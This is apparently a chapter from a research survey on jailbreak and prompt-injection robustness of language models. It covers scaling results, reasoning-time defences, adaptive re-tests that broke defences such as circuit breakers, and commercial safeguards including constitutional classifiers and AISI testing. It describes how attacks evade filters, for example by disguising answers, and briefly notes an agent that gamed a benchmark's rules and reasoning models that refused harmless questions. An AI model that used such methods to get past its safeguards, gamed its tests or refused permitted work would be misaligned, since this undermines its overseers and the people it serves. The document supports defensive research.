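Mazeika and colleagues found no relation between size and robustness within six families of chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Robustness differed greatly between families, so training seemed to matter far more than size. This appears to contradict the steady improvement with size in the Qwen2.5 chat models, but a later experiment on Qwen2.5 suggests that the effect of size depends on the attack.

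In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked each model in three ways, with up to ten steps for each of 200 HarmBench requests. The table shows the share of requests for which the attack succeeded, as judged by Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | GCG | Rewriting by a second model | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 81% | 97% | 98% |
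| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Tulu 3 8B, trained on example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen3 4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3 4B with safety training | 67% | 75% | 83% |

Larger Qwen2.5 models resisted GCG better, but size made almost no difference against the other two attacks, so an attacker could use one of those instead.

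Ehghaghi and colleagues also measured the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, it rose 20-fold for GCG and 2.8-fold for templates. Most of the 20-fold rise comes from running a larger model. Each GCG step runs the target model on 128 candidate texts, and each run takes about 15 times as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest. By their formula for computation, GCG needed at most about twice as many steps on the largest model. An attacker can also search on a small model and reuse the resulting strings on another model. Strings made on the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked on Qwen3 8B for 15% of requests.

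Training affected the results much more than model size did. Tulu 3's developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training, so the stages can be compared. The model was most robust after the first stage, in which it learned to imitate good answers. Preference training and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers made it easier to jailbreak, probably because neither stage rewarded refusals enough. Template attacks succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage and 90% after the last.

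Safety training can also make some attacks easier. After safety training on harmful requests in natural language, Qwen3 4B resisted rewritten requests better, but GCG's success rate against it rose from 36% to 67%.

Mazeika and colleagues had seen a milder form of this problem when they trained a seven-billion-parameter chat model against GCG. They saved time by keeping a pool of 180 attacked prompts and updating a few at each training step, rather than starting every attack from scratch. GCG then succeeded 5.9% of the time against their model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. The training also made every other attack less successful, but it had much less effect on attacks unlike GCG, such as those in which a second model rewrites the prompt. It also seems to have reduced the model's general ability somewhat, since the model scored 6.0 on a conversation benchmark where a comparable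 model scored 6.5. Adaptive attacks have since broken several other defences that work by retraining the model, including circuit breakers.

Comparisons across model families are weak evidence about the effect of size, because the models differ in much more than size. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found lower attack success for larger models, but with only seven models the trend could easily be chance (a correlation of −0.64, p = 0.12). Attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time on Mistral 7B and 18.4% on Llama 3.1 8B, although the two models are similar in size. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), which tested multi-turn attacks on ten models, found practically no correlation between size and attack success (−0.12).

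The learned reward functions on the 2021 list don't become steadily more robust with size either. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. The middle-sized one, with three billion parameters, was generally the most robust, and one attack worked better the larger the model was.

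### Reasoning time as a defence

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and its developer can let it write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this extra computation makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. They didn't adversarially train the models or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

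Most of their tasks had an unambiguous rule. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page containing planted instructions. For most of these tasks, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. This was true even of many attacks that used the model's weights to optimise its internal input directly, which ordinary users can't do.

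When Zaremba and colleagues applied a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks to 60 harmful requests, longer reasoning improved resistance. But when a second model kept rewriting the request, the attack succeeded within a few attempts, however long o1 reasoned.

Zaremba and colleagues blame the scoring for this failure. The attacker often removed any sign of bad intent from the request, so answering the new version might not break OpenAI's policy, but the judge still compared the answer with the original request. This is a fair objection to calling every such case a jailbreak, though someone who wants the information may still get it.

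They also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. The testers collected 20 successful prompts at each level, but the average number of attempts per success rose from 11.0 at the lowest level to about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

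Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same pattern in open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. As they raised the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to ignoring about 75%, and its success rate at protecting a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. Qwen3 8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every limit.

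The benefit depends on hiding the reasoning from the attacker. When Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning text itself, longer reasoning made every result worse, and on harmful requests robustness fell by 20% to 40%. If each token has at least a small chance p of revealing something forbidden, the chance over L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The harm depends on the attacker's aim. Dangerous instructions are as harmful in the model's reasoning as in its answer, but a planted command that the model mentions and then ignores may do no harm.

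Other tests that varied how much a model reasoned mostly found that reasoning made it more robust, though not with every increase. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* reports that a model was substantially more robust with its thinking mode on. In *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026), an automated attack on GPT-5 succeeded on 14% of HarmBench requests with minimal reasoning, 23% with low reasoning and none with medium.

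A reasoning model can be easier to jailbreak than the chat model it came from and still become more robust when it reasons for longer. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared open chat models with reasoning models made from them, all with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. On one set of adversarial prompts, the share of attacks that failed dropped from 80% to 20% after the models learned to reason from a stronger model's output. Other reasoning models became too cautious. Those trained on worked examples of reasoning refused 83% of harmless ethics questions, up from 0.5%.

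### Images as a route to jailbreaks

Many chatbots also accept images, which, unlike text, attackers can change continuously. An image encoder turns the image into numbers that the language model processes together with the prompt. An attacker with the model's weights can follow gradients from the answer back to the pixels, so PGD works much as it does on a classifier. In HarmBench's tests, PGD attacks on images had relatively high success rates, while writing the harmful request into the image had low ones. Small changes to an image can therefore weaken refusals that hold up in text, and chatbots that accept images share the unsolved weakness of image classifiers.

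Longer reasoning gave o1 only a weak defence against adversarial images. Zaremba and colleagues gave a version of the model pictures that other researchers had altered, within an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, to fool Google's Bard rather than o1. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pictures caused wrong labels 46% of the time, and 39% of the time with the most reasoning.

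A more robust image encoder helps much more. McDonald and colleagues compared three versions of LLaVA-v1.5, an open model that answers questions about images. The scores are averages for the models under attack on two captioning and two question-answering tests.

| Version | Adversarial training | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | none | 1.0 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | image encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet, ε = 2/255 | 20.1 |
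| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | image encoder trained on web-scale data, then the whole model trained to follow instructions, ε = 8/255 | 61.5 |

The training of the strongest version resembles AdvXL's, which also used web images and captions.

McDonald and colleagues then put an insulting sentence into a picture and used PGD to make each model repeat it. In some runs, they told the model to ignore any text in the image. The instruction made the attack much harder on the most robust model, had little effect on the middle one, and did not protect the ordinary one. They concluded that instructions and extra reasoning help only if the model can still interpret the altered image correctly. This would explain why o1 gained so little, although the experiment had only two runs per condition.

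Successful attacks on the most robust version also looked different. PGD had to change a football's visible shape to make the model call it a cube, much as attacks on the CIFAR-10 record model sometimes changed what people saw. These results are encouraging for image robustness, but the scores measure captions and answers to harmless questions, so they don't show how often a model with a robust encoder would still refuse a dangerous request.

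### Whether scale helped as it did for images

The fairest comparison with the image experiments is the work of Howe and colleagues on adversarially trained text classifiers, because both have a correct label and a limit on what the attacker may change. In both, most of the robustness came from adversarial training, and larger models learned more from each attacked example. Attacks on the text classifiers succeeded less than 5% of the time. Counted the same way, attacks succeed on about 21% of the images that the CIFAR-10 record model otherwise gets right. These rates are not directly comparable, because the text attacker could only add a few tokens in a place the defender had trained for, while the image attacker could change every pixel.

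None of the experiments on jailbreaks proper resembles AdvXL, which combined a much larger model, far more varied data and adversarial training throughout. The chat model that Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG had only seven billion parameters, so adversarial training at a much larger scale might still make chatbots considerably harder to jailbreak. Without such training, increasing model size has helped mainly against GCG, the slowest of the attacks, and hardly at all against templates and rewritten requests.

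## Re-testing published defences with adaptive attacks

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it first. In a re-test, other researchers try to break the published defence with an adaptive attack, one designed for that defence. In three large re-tests between 2018 and 2025, researchers examined 34 defences for image classifiers and language models and at least partly broke 32 of them. They chose which defences to examine, so this is not the failure rate of all published defences.

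### Why fixed attacks overstate robustness

A developer who tests a defence on a fixed set of attacks can keep adjusting the defence until all of them fail, but an attacker who then studies it can try attacks outside that set. Security researchers therefore assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that dates from nineteenth-century cryptography.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email. AgentDojo tests prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads while working for someone else, unlike a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker. AgentDojo's ready-made attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, even with no defence added. An attack that adapted to the model's responses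 succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A useless defence added to GPT-5 Mini would therefore have appeared perfectly robust if its developer had run only the ready-made attack.

### Image defences in 2018 and 2020

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine image defences from one leading conference. The developers of all nine had claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the network. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, which means that they left gradient attacks without a useful direction to follow but did not remove the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues found three causes and a way around each:

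- Some defences include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. The attacker gets around it with a smooth approximation, as in the later correction to MeanSparse.
- Some add randomness. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Some run a long inner computation, such as an optimisation loop, and the gradient explodes or vanishes on its way through. The attacker reformulates the problem to avoid the loop.

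RobustBench's three entry conditions exclude much the same designs.

Six of the seven defences that obfuscated gradients fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy, and the seventh kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. The two that did not were both forms of adversarial training. One was the method of Mądry and colleagues, whose original claims held up.

Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of a faulty test. One is a success rate below 100% when the attacker may change an image without limit. The attacker could then replace the image with a different picture, so any failure means the attack is not working properly. Another sign is that an attack that only queries the model does better than one that uses its gradients.

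Developers responded by including adaptive tests with more of their new defences, from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* found these tests inadequate for all thirteen defences it examined. Developers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The paper's successful attacks used only known techniques and were consistently simpler than the developers' attacks. All the developers who replied to the re-testers agreed that the attacks worked.

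No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and the paper concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Later work with AI agents has weakened that conclusion.

### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published a re-test of twelve language-model defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, whereas most of the developers had reported attack success rates close to zero.

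| Group | Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | marks trusted text and tells the model to focus on it | above 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | adds text optimised to block known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit breakers | disrupts the internal states behind harmful answers | 100% |
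| Training | StruQ | trains the model on attacked examples | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | trains the model to separate trusted from untrusted text | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | a separate classifier flags suspicious text | 90% to 94% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | a separate classifier flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | checks whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | bypassed in every case |
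| Secret knowledge | MELON | runs the agent again on a different task and compares its actions | 95% |

The tests of RPO and circuit breakers measured jailbreaks and the other ten measured prompt injection, so the study provides more evidence about prompt injection than about refusals.

Nasr and colleagues defined three levels of access. The attacker may have the model's weights and gradients, may see only its outputs and their probabilities, or may see only the outputs. They used four families of attack:

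- Gradient attacks work like GCG. Nasr and colleagues consider these unreliable for text and used them only against RPO.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding attempts that come closer to success.
- Search attacks have a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts.
- Human attackers took part in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

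These ideas were already known, but more effort went into fitting them to each defence. That effort was sometimes unnecessary. Against MELON, which relies on a hidden second run of the agent, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence and 95% of the time with a full description.

The underlying model also affects how often attacks succeed, though the headline figures partly hide this. The next table gives the share of AgentDojo scenarios in which an attack succeeded. The search attack had up to 800 attempts per scenario.

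| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ready-made attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack | Ordinary tasks completed by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
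| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Nasr and colleagues wrote that prompting defences add no robustness. That fits the Gemini results, but Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. They expect a larger attack budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but did not test this. PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

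The study did not limit the attacker's computation. It tested whether a defence could be broken, regardless of the effort required, so a defence that failed after a day of computation on a cluster of chips still counted as broken. The successful searches on AgentDojo give some indication of that effort. Against Gemini, the median number of attempts rose from 13 with no defence to 46 with PIGuard, which is still few.

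The scores are also not comparable across defences. Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each defence's original test, so the tasks and the definition of success vary, and they picked the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence.

Nasr and colleagues also left out a promising class of defence, used in systems such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, so planted instructions can't add new actions. The attack would have failed by design in most of the chosen scenarios. They point out that such systems suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. Even so, the study's poor results apply to defences that rely on a model recognising or ignoring an attack, not to every way of building a secure agent.

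### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, proposed a defence that doesn't depend on anticipating attacks. A model trained to refuse can still produce the harmful answer once an attacker gets past the refusal. Because many different prompts can lead to the same harmful answer, the defence targets the internal states, or representations, that the model passes through while writing it.

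They retrained the model on two sets of text, one of harmful answers and one of ordinary conversations and proper refusals. In simplified form, the training minimises

c₁ · max(0, cos(h, h₀)) + c₂ · ‖r − r₀‖

Here h₀ is the original model's internal state on a harmful text and h is the retrained model's state on the same text. Their cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Minimising the first term turns h away from h₀ until the two are at right angles, and the model's answer breaks down. In the second term, r₀ and r are the two models' states on harmless text, which should stay the same. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

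In the original evaluation, the defence cut the average success rate across nine attacks and a test with no attack from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B. Llama's score on a conversation benchmark fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. The model that Mazeika and colleagues had adversarially trained against GCG averaged 31.7% on the same tests.

The results of one of the nine attacks gave reason for doubt. That attack can change the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model by any amount, even if they no longer match real words. By the reasoning of Athalye and colleagues, it should always succeed, but its reported success rates were 9.6% for Llama and 15.7% for Mistral.

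In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repeated this attack a month later with a different optimiser and starting point. It succeeded 51.7% of the time on Llama and 57.2% on Mistral. Both rates rose to 100% when they also sampled 20 answers per request during the attack. A manual check suggested that false positives from the judge had not inflated the result.

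The attack's success against circuit breakers refutes their reported resistance to it. The same attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers. Because the attacker needs the model's weights, these results don't show what a person typing ordinary text could achieve.

Nasr and colleagues supplied much of that missing evidence with a reinforcement-learning attack that writes ordinary text and reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench. But the attacker's reward depended partly on the probability the model gave to a harmful answer, which a commercial service may not reveal. Nasr and colleagues also classed circuit breakers as training against known attacks, although Zou and colleagues had trained on harmful answers and offered the method as an alternative to adversarial training.

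The two re-tests largely refute the claim that circuit breakers work against any attack. Neither measured how much extra work the method causes an attacker, so they don't show that it is useless. It may still stop many ready-made jailbreaks.

### Human and automated attackers

For image classifiers, automated attacks that need little computation, such as PGD, find adversarial examples far better than any person could. Nasr and colleagues regard this as unusual. In most of computer security, people use software tools but find the important weaknesses themselves, and attacks on language models have so far followed that pattern. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that language models had also made the field's problems less clearly defined.

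Nasr and colleagues compared human contestants with their automated search attack in 29 AgentDojo scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people because only one member of a large group had to succeed in each scenario, whereas the search ran only once. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The study therefore shows that a large group of motivated people beats one run of the search, but not that a typical person does.

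AI agents have since made automated attacks stronger. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents such as Claude Code more than 30 published attack algorithms and a script for scoring new ones, then let them work on improvements by themselves. It tested the new algorithms on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that screens text for other models. The best one got 80% of 40 weapons-related requests past the model, compared with 48% for the best published algorithm. Against the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign model, a new algorithm succeeded every time, while the best earlier algorithm succeeded 82% of the time after it was tuned.

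Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning known ideas, and agents that started with only GCG did much worse. The algorithms also need the target's weights, and they were compared with other algorithms rather than with people. In one run, the agent eventually improved its score by breaking the rules of the test, for example by using longer attack strings than allowed, so someone still has to check an automated re-test.

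*GPT-Red* (2026) directly compares human attackers with a language model that learned to attack by playing against other models. The researchers tested the model on prompt-injection tasks from a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). In the contest, 464 people made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models and broke all of them, although success rates per attempt ranged from only 0.5% to 8.5%. GPT-Red's attacks had a substantially higher average success rate than the human ones on the same tasks. The researchers caution that this does not make the model better than people at every kind of attack.

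*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites similar results from 1,674 people who attempted 30 language-model challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. If participants chose their own approach, some of this gap may reflect skill, since the more skilled ones may have been more likely to automate.

The 2025 finding that people beat automated methods therefore no longer holds for at least some prompt injection. It may still hold for jailbreaks, where an attacking model has more trouble telling whether it has succeeded. It is easy to check whether an agent sent the email that the injected instructions asked for, but judging whether an answer gives real help with a dangerous task takes expertise.

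### Agents that re-test image defences

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could re-test defences as researchers did in 2018 and 2020. An agent receives the code of an image defence and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within the usual ℓ∞ limit. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images falls below half of its clean accuracy.

The benchmark has 51 defence implementations from real research code and 24 simplified ones from a Google self-study course. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent broke 75% of the simplified defences but only 13% of the real ones. The paper's counts for the 13% figure vary between six and nine of 51. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent broke more of the real defences (21%) but fewer of the simplified ones (54%).

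Most of the difficulty came before the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable, so that it could compute gradients through them. A one-step gradient attack then worked on 13, and a full PGD attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacks. Low scores on real code therefore partly reflect the agents' poor programming rather than robust defences.

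Scores had risen quickly by the conference version that July, in which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the simplified ones. A combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. These models are now more than a year old, and current ones are much better programmers, so they would probably do better.

### Research practice and layered systems

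Re-tests of language-model defences found mistakes that image researchers had already identified. Nasr and colleagues report that most language-model defences in 2025 were tested on old lists of prompts or against generic attacks with a small budget. The researchers advise developers to spend time trying to break their own defences by hand and to make it easy for others to try.

Releasing code does not always make it possible for others to re-test a defence. While building their benchmark, Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers on image defences with public code, but could get the defences from only 46 of them to run. The others usually failed because of outdated libraries or missing instructions. Many published defences may never have been tested independently because nobody else can run them.

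Recent papers include adaptive tests, but a good score is still hard to judge. *APEX* (October 2026), a paper on protecting agents, reports a 0% success rate for its own adaptive attacks on two benchmarks. Its developers also tried an automated attack on AgentDojo, but left out the results because it did little better than the original attacks. They acknowledge that a proper test there would need stronger attacks. *Claudini* proposes a higher minimum standard, under which a defence should withstand attacks that AI agents have developed specifically against it.

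Re-tests are less informative about commercial systems, which usually combine several safeguards. Layering alone may not add much protection, however. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that combinations of weak image defences were not significantly harder to break than their parts. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the search attack succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Adding a second safeguard lowered that rate to 95% with PromptGuard, 82% with Model Armor and 64% with PIGuard.

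After each attempt on a filter, the search attack received the filter's decision and confidence score, and it could try hundreds of times without consequences. A commercial operator can hide the score and suspend suspicious accounts. The median successful attack on MetaSecAlign with PIGuard took 93 attempts, enough for an operator to notice, although an attacker could practise on a similar system first.

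## Tests of deployed language models

A company that sells access to a language model can add extra safeguards and watch for attackers. Since 2025, some developers have made universal jailbreaks much harder to find, at least for requests about the most dangerous weapons. But by December 2025 British government testers had found one in every system they had examined, and in July 2026 a research group jailbroke two of four leading models at an estimated cost of under $300 each.

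### Safeguards around a commercial model

A model's training to refuse is usually only one of several defenses against jailbreaks. The developer may add a classifier that checks each request before the model answers, and another that checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off. Some developers also monitor the model's hidden reasoning or its activations, the numbers the network computes to produce each word. The developer can also investigate and ban accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifiers.

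These layers change the threat model. Failed attacks on a downloaded image classifier cost almost nothing, but on a commercial service every attempt costs money and every failure gives the operator a chance to notice. A useful test therefore measures how much time and money an attacker needs to find a jailbreak before losing access. Such a service resembles the kind of system that Hendrycks and colleagues had thought practical to defend, a private one that allows few queries.

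Most of these tests look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a jailbreak that works on only one question is little help to someone without expertise who is trying to make a weapon. The process takes many steps, and that person needs detailed and correct help with most of them but can't check the answers. In their rough model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. With ten steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't retry, so the real chance could be much higher.

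### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Sharma and colleagues work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Their classifiers are named after a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules on what to allow and block. The rules allow explanations of school chemistry, for example, but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

A language model without refusal training uses the rules to write many harmless and harmful questions and answers. The developers translate and paraphrase these texts, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and have a model invent new attacks. They then train two language models as classifiers on the results and on harmless text from other sources. One checks the input, and the other estimates after every output token whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. When a new danger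 appears, the developers can change the rules and generate new training data.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions. The first was a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They paid outsiders to red-team it, or attack it to find weaknesses, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417) on ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives, and none got more than five answers with full detail.

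The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. The best reports mostly exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others earned points with very long answers. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a programming error that a test of the output classifier alone would have missed. The error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

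The second version was practical to deploy, but its rules covered only chemical weapons. It reduced the success rate of a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to the broader CBRN rules, the system wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

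They also estimated how much each layer contributed, using a sample of the prompts from the paid red-teaming. These prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no refusal training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and then adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%.

### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

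The rules made the task easier than a real attack. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate suspicious users and update the classifiers when someone found a weakness. Even so, a system that blocked over 95% of automated attacks lasted five days against a few hundred people. As with research defences, a high score on attacks prepared in advance did not reliably predict how well the system would withstand human attackers.

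### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two families of attack that got past the earlier design. In one, the attacker scatters a forbidden request across harmless-looking material and has the model reassemble it. In the other, the model disguises its answer so that it looks harmless to a classifier that checks the answer without the question.

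Such disguises can make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise could preserve more of the model's ability.

The solution was an "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the question. It cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair of classifiers, so Cunningham and colleagues put a much cheaper test in front of it. This test is a linear probe, which computes

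p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of the model's activations at a given token, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the total into a probability of harm. The guarded model has already computed a, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters.

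In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the exchange classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. Anthropic's paid red-teamers attacked each stage of the design. The table counts "high-risk" jailbreaks, meaning those that got at least half of the unguarded model's detail on more than five of eight questions.

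| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Compute, earlier design = 100 | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

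Attackers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. The evidence that it is more robust than the earlier design is weak because the counts of high-risk jailbreaks are so small. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and prizes partway through the series.

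Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation for Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7% for the first system. It also reports 87% fewer refusals of harmless requests relative to the original figure of 0.38%, but the reduction is only about a third relative to the 0.073% in the table.

Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that no paid red-teaming participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A few thousand hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak therefore shows that most skilled people will fail to find one, but it doesn't rule out success by the best-equipped attackers.

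### Government tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models, often before their release. In December 2025, in its first public survey of the results, AISI reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. "Universal" here means that a jailbreak works across a range of requests, not that it works on every company's model.

The time needed to find a jailbreak has risen sharply in some cases. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compares two models released six months apart and finds that the second took 40 times as much expert effort to break for certain kinds of request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) gives the times as ten minutes and seven hours. He also reports that finding a jailbreak took about five hours for help with biological misuse but ten minutes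 for other harmful content.

The 40-fold increase comes from one pair of models, so it isn't an average rate of progress. Seven hours is also less than an expert's working day. But few would-be attackers have that expertise, and AISI's testers presumably became more skilled between the two tests, which would mean the safeguards improved by more than the increase in hours.

Davies attributes the improvement to developers' investment in safeguards rather than to smarter models. Across the models AISI tested, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). This agrees with the laboratory experiments, in which training mattered far more than model size.

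Safeguards against help with cyberattacks have been weaker. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in 2026 AISI developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over many steps. Penligent, a security company, summarised OpenAI's safety document for the next model, GPT-5.6. According to its summary, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected to find similar ones.

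The longer times for biology don't apply to every dangerous subject. Cyber requests may be harder to filter, since people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

Developers mostly compare a new model with their own previous one. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, instead ran the same attacks on models from four companies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

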